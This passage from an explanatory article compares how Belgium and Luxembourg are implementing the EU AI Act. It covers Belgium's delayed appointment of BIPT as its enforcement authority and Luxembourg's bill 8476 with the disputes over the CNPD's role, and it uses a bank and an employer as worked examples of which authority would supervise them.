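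Belgium did win an AI Factory Antenna the same month, as did twelve other countries inside and outside the EU, according to European Newsroom. An antenna gives local users access to AI Factories elsewhere. Belgium's will connect to the factories around the LUMI supercomputer in Finland and JUPITER in Germany, according to slides from VSC, the Flemish supercomputer centre. Focus on Belgium's *Belgium Positions Itself at the Heart of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) wrongly described the antenna as a "large-scale" AI factory in Belgium.

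The antenna may still be useful. A small company that wants to train a model mainly needs computing time and someone to explain how to use it, and the machine's location matters less. Luyten, in *AI Factory Antenna connects Belgian organisations to European AI infrastructure*, says that businesses, public authorities and researchers will also get training and help with data. In February, Matz expected the antenna to launch in April 2026.

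The EU also plans AI Gigafactories, which are much larger and more expensive than AI Factories. Belgium was not a candidate to host one when it applied for the AI Factory. By February 2026 Matz had asked her officials to study the opportunities and was waiting for their first results before deciding.

### How many companies use AI

In 2025, 34.54% of Belgian companies used at least one AI technology, compared with an EU average of 19.95%, Belga reported, citing the annual overview of the digital economy by the economy ministry (SPF Economie). Belgium was in the European top five, according to the ministry's press release, *La Belgique parmi les leaders européens en matière d'IA*.

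In 2024, 24.71% of firms in Belgium and about 24% in Luxembourg used AI, according to Eurostat, both far above the EU average at the time. Luxembourg's supercomputer and Belgium's lack of an AI Factory had therefore made little visible difference to how many firms used AI. This is not surprising, because most companies that use AI buy a finished product rather than train a model. In Belgium, the most common uses include analysing text, generating written or spoken content and automating office work.

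The share of Belgian companies using AI rose by almost ten percentage points between 2024 and 2025, without a new national plan. That weakens Agoria's case if the goal is simply for more companies to use AI, but less so for small firms. Just over 28% of them used AI in 2025, compared with over 76% of large firms.

A company that pays for a foreign chatbot also counts the same in the figures as one that develops its own system. Van Lysebettens told Matz that nearly all European investment in AI goes to suppliers outside Europe, and asked how the government would ensure that Belgium's economy benefits.

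## The authorities chosen to enforce the AI Act

Belgium has indicated which body should lead enforcement of the AI Act but had not appointed it by June 2026. On 17 June, the Future of Life Institute found no market surveillance or notifying authority in Belgium. It reported that the telecoms regulator BIPT was expected to become the main market surveillance authority, based on the federal coalition agreement for 2025–2029. Luxembourg has had a full plan since 23 December 2024, when its government filed bill 8476, but the bill had not become law by 31 July 2026. In the latest known step, the Conseil d'État (2026), which reviews Luxembourg's bills, issued a critical opinion on 10 July 2026. Parliament printed the opinion on 28 August.

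The Chambre des représentants de Belgique's *Projet de loi modifiant la loi du 3 décembre 2017* (2026), a bill of 9 November 2026, amends the law that created the Data Protection Authority. Its title mentions neither AI nor BIPT, so it is probably not the missing law.

Like Belgium, at least nine other EU states have picked or proposed a communications regulator for a leading role. Luxembourg is the only state in the Future of Life Institute's overview that plans to make its data protection authority, CNPD, the single point of contact.

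### Why Belgium chose BIPT

BIPT already does similar work. It checks radio equipment on the Belgian market, such as wireless routers, under the kind of EU product law that the AI Act builds on. It is also Belgium's coordinator for the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms. In that role it supervises platforms and hosting companies based in Belgium, handles users' complaints and approves "trusted flaggers", organisations that report illegal content and whose reports platforms must prioritise. The Commission supervises the largest platforms.

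A planned law would also give BIPT a role under the Data Act, which covers access to data from connected devices. The maker of a smart thermostat could then deal with one regulator about the device's radio, data and AI.

BIPT has less experience with discrimination in recruitment or with police work, and it cannot be the only authority. For high-risk AI used by the police, migration services and courts, the Act requires a data protection authority or a body that meets similar conditions. Belgium's separate supervisor for police data is an obvious candidate. For AI directly linked to financial services, the Act names the financial supervisor. A Belgian law therefore has to divide the work among several authorities, even if BIPT leads.

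Until a law grants them, BIPT cannot use the Act's powers of investigation.

### What happened with the Digital Services Act

Belgium's experience with the Digital Services Act suggests this could take a while. EU countries had to name a coordinator by 17 February 2024. Online platforms fall under the communities' media policy as well as federal telecoms law, so the federal parliament could not settle everything alone. In May 2024, the federal state and the three communities signed a cooperation agreement under which BIPT would coordinate and the communities' media regulators would keep their own powers.

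The agreement took effect in January 2025, almost eleven months after the EU deadline. Every parliament concerned must approve such an agreement, and Belgium also held federal and regional elections in June 2024. About eight months of the delay came after the governments had agreed who should do the work.

Responsibility for the AI Act could be harder to divide. The Act's high-risk list includes school admissions, a matter for the communities, and recruitment, which involves the regions' public job centres. But the Act is largely a product law, and product safety is a federal matter. The federal government could argue that it may appoint BIPT for most systems on its own, and seek an agreement with the communities and regions only on the disputed areas. That would be quicker, but a community that disagreed could challenge the federal law in the Constitutional Court.

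Federalism cannot fully explain Belgium's delay. Of the six EU states without any authority in June 2026, only Belgium and Austria are federations. The others are Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece. Luxembourg, which has a single parliament, is also late.

### Luxembourg's bill 8476

Elisabeth Margue, the minister responsible, told a parliamentary committee that Luxembourg was the first member state to put such a bill before its parliament, according to the Chambre des Députés' *Procès-verbal de la réunion du 3 juin 2025* (2025). A year later, several other states had overtaken Luxembourg.

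The bill adds no new duties for companies. Margue said it only names the authorities and sets out the sanctions. The government decided against creating a new AI regulator, arguing in the explanatory memorandum to *Projet de loi 8476* (Chambre des Députés, 2026) that supervisors need to know the sector in which a system operates. Existing authorities would therefore supervise AI in their own fields, and the CNPD would supervise the rest.

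| Authority | AI it would supervise under the bill as filed |
|---|---|
| CNPD, data protection | Everything not given to another authority |
| CSSF, financial supervisor | Systems that the firms under its supervision sell or use |
| Commissariat aux assurances, insurance supervisor | Systems that insurers under its supervision sell or use |
| ILNAS, standards and product safety institute | AI in products such as toys and lifts, and in critical infrastructure |
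| ILR, network regulator | Use of AI by important operators of critical infrastructure |
| ALMPS, planned medicines agency | AI in medical devices and diagnostic tests |
| ALIA, audiovisual regulator | Labelling of deepfakes and other AI-generated content |
| Judicial control authority | AI that courts and prosecutors use in their judicial work |

CNPD would coordinate the others as the single point of contact. The authorities would act case by case rather than examine every system before it goes on sale. They would have powers to demand documents, carry out inspections and restrict a product.

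An authority could issue a warning, a reprimand or a fine. The Act sets its highest fines for prohibited practices, and the bill repeats the Act's two lower maximums: €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of most other duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false or incomplete information. The maximum is the higher of the two amounts, or the lower for small and medium-sized companies. Companies could appeal to the administrative tribunal, which could change or annul the decision.

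Three bodies would serve as notifying authorities: ILNAS through its accreditation office, the government's data protection commissariat, and the medicines agency for medical devices.

The bill also requires CNPD to run at least one regulatory sandbox and allows the other authorities to open their own. CNPD has some experience from the *Sandkëscht*, a sandbox it has run since May 2024 in which organisations test whether new projects comply with data protection law. CNPD's *Avis de la Commission nationale pour la protection des données* (2025), its opinion on the bill, suggests charging larger companies to take part, since the Act guarantees free access only to small firms and start-ups.

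### The dispute over CNPD's role

Margue argued for CNPD on the grounds that the Act mainly protects people against improper uses of their personal data. According to the memorandum, which is more modest, many AI systems process such data and so already fall under CNPD's supervision. This is the better argument, because much of the Act concerns product safety. A faulty AI controller in a lift can injure someone without using any personal data, and the bill makes ILNAS responsible for that case.

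FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, objected that the choice could discourage AI companies from settling in the country, because it suggests that Luxembourg sees AI primarily as a data protection issue. Corinne Cahen, a member of parliament for the Democratic Party, quoted this objection in committee, but thought the arrangement at least lets companies know whom to contact.

CNPD supported its own appointment but partly agreed with its critics. It proposed renaming itself the Authority for the Regulation of Data and Artificial Intelligence (ARDIA) and changing its structure, so that people would not think AI supervision was limited to privacy. It also described its role as guiding compliance more than punishing violations. This may reassure companies, but it leaves unclear how firmly CNPD would use its power to fine.

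Staffing is another difficulty. Margue said that finding specialists would be a challenge for all the authorities and called on them to work together. Cahen recalled that ILNAS had once refused new tasks under an EU law on accessibility for disabled people, which forced the government to create a separate office. Bill 8476 would make ILNAS both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority for AI.

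In September 2026, RTL Lëtzebuerg's *CNPD* reported that Philippe Ney would replace Tine Larsen as CNPD's president in November, and that Andreea Monnat, from the national research fund, would join the board. Ney was in office by 24 November, according to Paperjam's *La CNPD remporte un GPA Award pour Daaz*.

### Certifying and supervising police systems

The bill would make CNPD a notified body as well as a market surveillance authority for high-risk AI meant for the police, immigration services and asylum authorities. CNPD could therefore certify a facial recognition system for the police and later have to investigate whether the same system breaks the rules.

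The Act itself creates this apparent conflict of interest. Normally a provider that needs a certificate can choose among notified bodies, which are often private companies. For systems intended for these public authorities, Article 43 instead requires the responsible market surveillance authority to act as the notified body. One likely advantage is that fewer outsiders see sensitive details of police technology.

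CNPD welcomed the role but found that the bill defines it too broadly. Article 43 covers only biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, whereas the bill covers every high-risk system intended for these authorities. A program that helps officials assess asylum applications would need a certificate from CNPD that EU law does not require. CNPD asked the government to limit the provision to biometrics, because a national law may not extend an EU regulation in this way. The Conseil d'État did not comment on this provision, so the mistake could remain unless the government or parliament corrects it.

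CNPD also concluded that the notifying authorities would not monitor its work as a notified body. The main outside check would then be the appeal that the Act requires for decisions on certificates. An appeal helps a company that CNPD has refused a certificate, but it does little for a person misidentified by a system that CNPD wrongly certified.

CNPD also pointed out that the bill contains no rule on fines for public bodies. It is therefore unclear whether CNPD may fine the police if they break the Act.

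The Act prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places unless their country passes a law that allows it in narrow cases. Margue said in June 2025 that the government had no plans for such a law.

### What the Conseil d'État wants changed

The Conseil d'État took more than 18 months to give its opinion, and it examined the bill as originally filed. Its objections matter because Luxembourg's parliament has to vote on a bill twice, at least three months apart, unless it and the Conseil d'État agree to skip the second vote. When the Conseil d'État objects formally, it refuses to waive that vote until the text changes.

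It objected formally on three points:

- **Notifying authorities.** Apart from medical devices, the bill does not divide the work between ILNAS and the government's data commissariat. A company that wanted to become a notified body would not know where to apply.
- **Rule-making.** The bill lets each market surveillance authority adopt regulations on its investigations and complaints. Under the constitution, only legally separate public establishments may receive such a power, and some of the authorities are ordinary parts of the administration.
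- **Overlapping complaints.** The bill has no rule for complaints about the same system that reach different authorities, which could then impose conflicting decisions or penalties.

The third point is the most serious in practice. Sven Clement of the Pirate Party had warned the committee about it a year earlier. He described a system that one authority approves and a company then brings into a second sector, where another authority sets different conditions. Margue answered that some overlap was inevitable under any division of work and that the CNPD's coordination would reduce the effects. The Conseil d'État wants a rule in the law, and a provision naming a lead authority for such cases would probably be enough.

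It also threatened a formal objection unless the government narrows the role of the financial supervisor, the CSSF. The bill would have the CSSF oversee any AI that a supervised firm sells or uses, while the Act covers only systems directly linked to financial services. Both the CSSF and the CNPD had already asked for the narrower role.

Much of the remaining criticism concerns unnecessary text. The Conseil d'État wants to delete provisions that repeat the Act, including the maximum fines, which would still apply through the Act.

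Two problems stem from other bills. The medicines agency does not exist yet, and the Conseil d'État will not waive the second vote until the law creating the agency is in force. The government could perhaps avoid the wait by instead naming the Health Directorate, which currently supervises medical devices. A planned sandbox at the data commissariat relied on a secure "trusted environment" for data, which the government removed from another bill in February 2026.

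### The fundamental rights authorities

Both countries have completed one task, listing their fundamental rights authorities. Belgium has 20 on the Commission's list, according to the Future of Life Institute, though other counts give 21. Luxembourg has three: CNPD, the audiovisual regulator ALIA and the labour inspectorate ITM. Its list dates from 31 October 2024, two days before the deadline, according to ALIA's opinion on the bill (2025).

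The difference partly reflects how the two states are organised. Belgium, Germany and Spain, which have the longest lists at 20 bodies each, all have strong regional governments. A long list does not necessarily mean better protection, and a person with a complaint may find it harder to tell which of 20 bodies is responsible.

The right to demand documents has little practical use while the high-risk duties are postponed. CNPD also doubts that its current powers under Luxembourg law are broad enough for the task, and has asked parliament to add the Act's right of access to the law that governs CNPD.

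### A bank's credit score and an employer's hiring tool

Suppose a bank uses AI to assess loan applicants and an employer uses it to rank job candidates. Both systems are high-risk.

| System | Luxembourg, under bill 8476 | Belgium |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's credit scoring | CSSF | A financial supervisor, unless Belgium uses the Act's option to choose another body |
| Employer's hiring tool | CNPD | Probably BIPT |

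It is less clear which authority is responsible when these cases overlap. If the bank uses the hiring tool for its own staff, the Luxembourg bill as filed would put CSSF in charge, because it supervises the bank. Under the change the Conseil d'État wants, CNPD would be in charge instead, because recruitment is not a financial service. If a shop that sells phones on credit uses the same scoring system as the bank, CNPD would supervise the shop and CSSF the bank, a situation for which the bill has no rule.

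The bank and the employer do not have to meet the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027, so the lack of an authority does limited harm for now. But the prohibitions already apply. Since February 2025, one of them has barred employers from using AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. This rule binds companies in Belgium and Luxembourg directly, whether or not their government has appointed an authority. But an authority cannot inspect a company, order it to stop or fine it until national law gives it the power to do so.

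Data protection authorities in both countries can still act if the tool misuses workers' personal data, and a rejected candidate can sue under equality law. These remedies mainly apply to the employer that used the tool. The AI Act also applies to the company that made it, and that part of the law is the hardest to enforce without a market surveillance authority.

A company that ignores the prohibitions now still risks being ordered to end the practice once an authority has its powers. Fines for the period before national law provided for them would be easier to challenge in court.

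The duty to label deepfakes has applied since 2 August 2026. ALIA plans to check labels both when companies develop a system and when someone publishes the content, but here too it cannot impose the Act's penalties for missing labels until the bill passes.

Authorities elsewhere in the EU can do part of the work. A manufacturer in Belgium can get its certificate from a notified body in another member state, and the certificate is valid throughout the EU. If another country restricts a dangerous system and the Commission finds the measure justified, all member states must act against that system. Luxembourg's bill gives this task to the authority responsible for the sector. Belgium has the same obligation but has not yet given any authority the power to carry it out. If a country fails to appoint its authorities, the Commission can take it to the EU's Court of Justice, although such cases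 usually take years.
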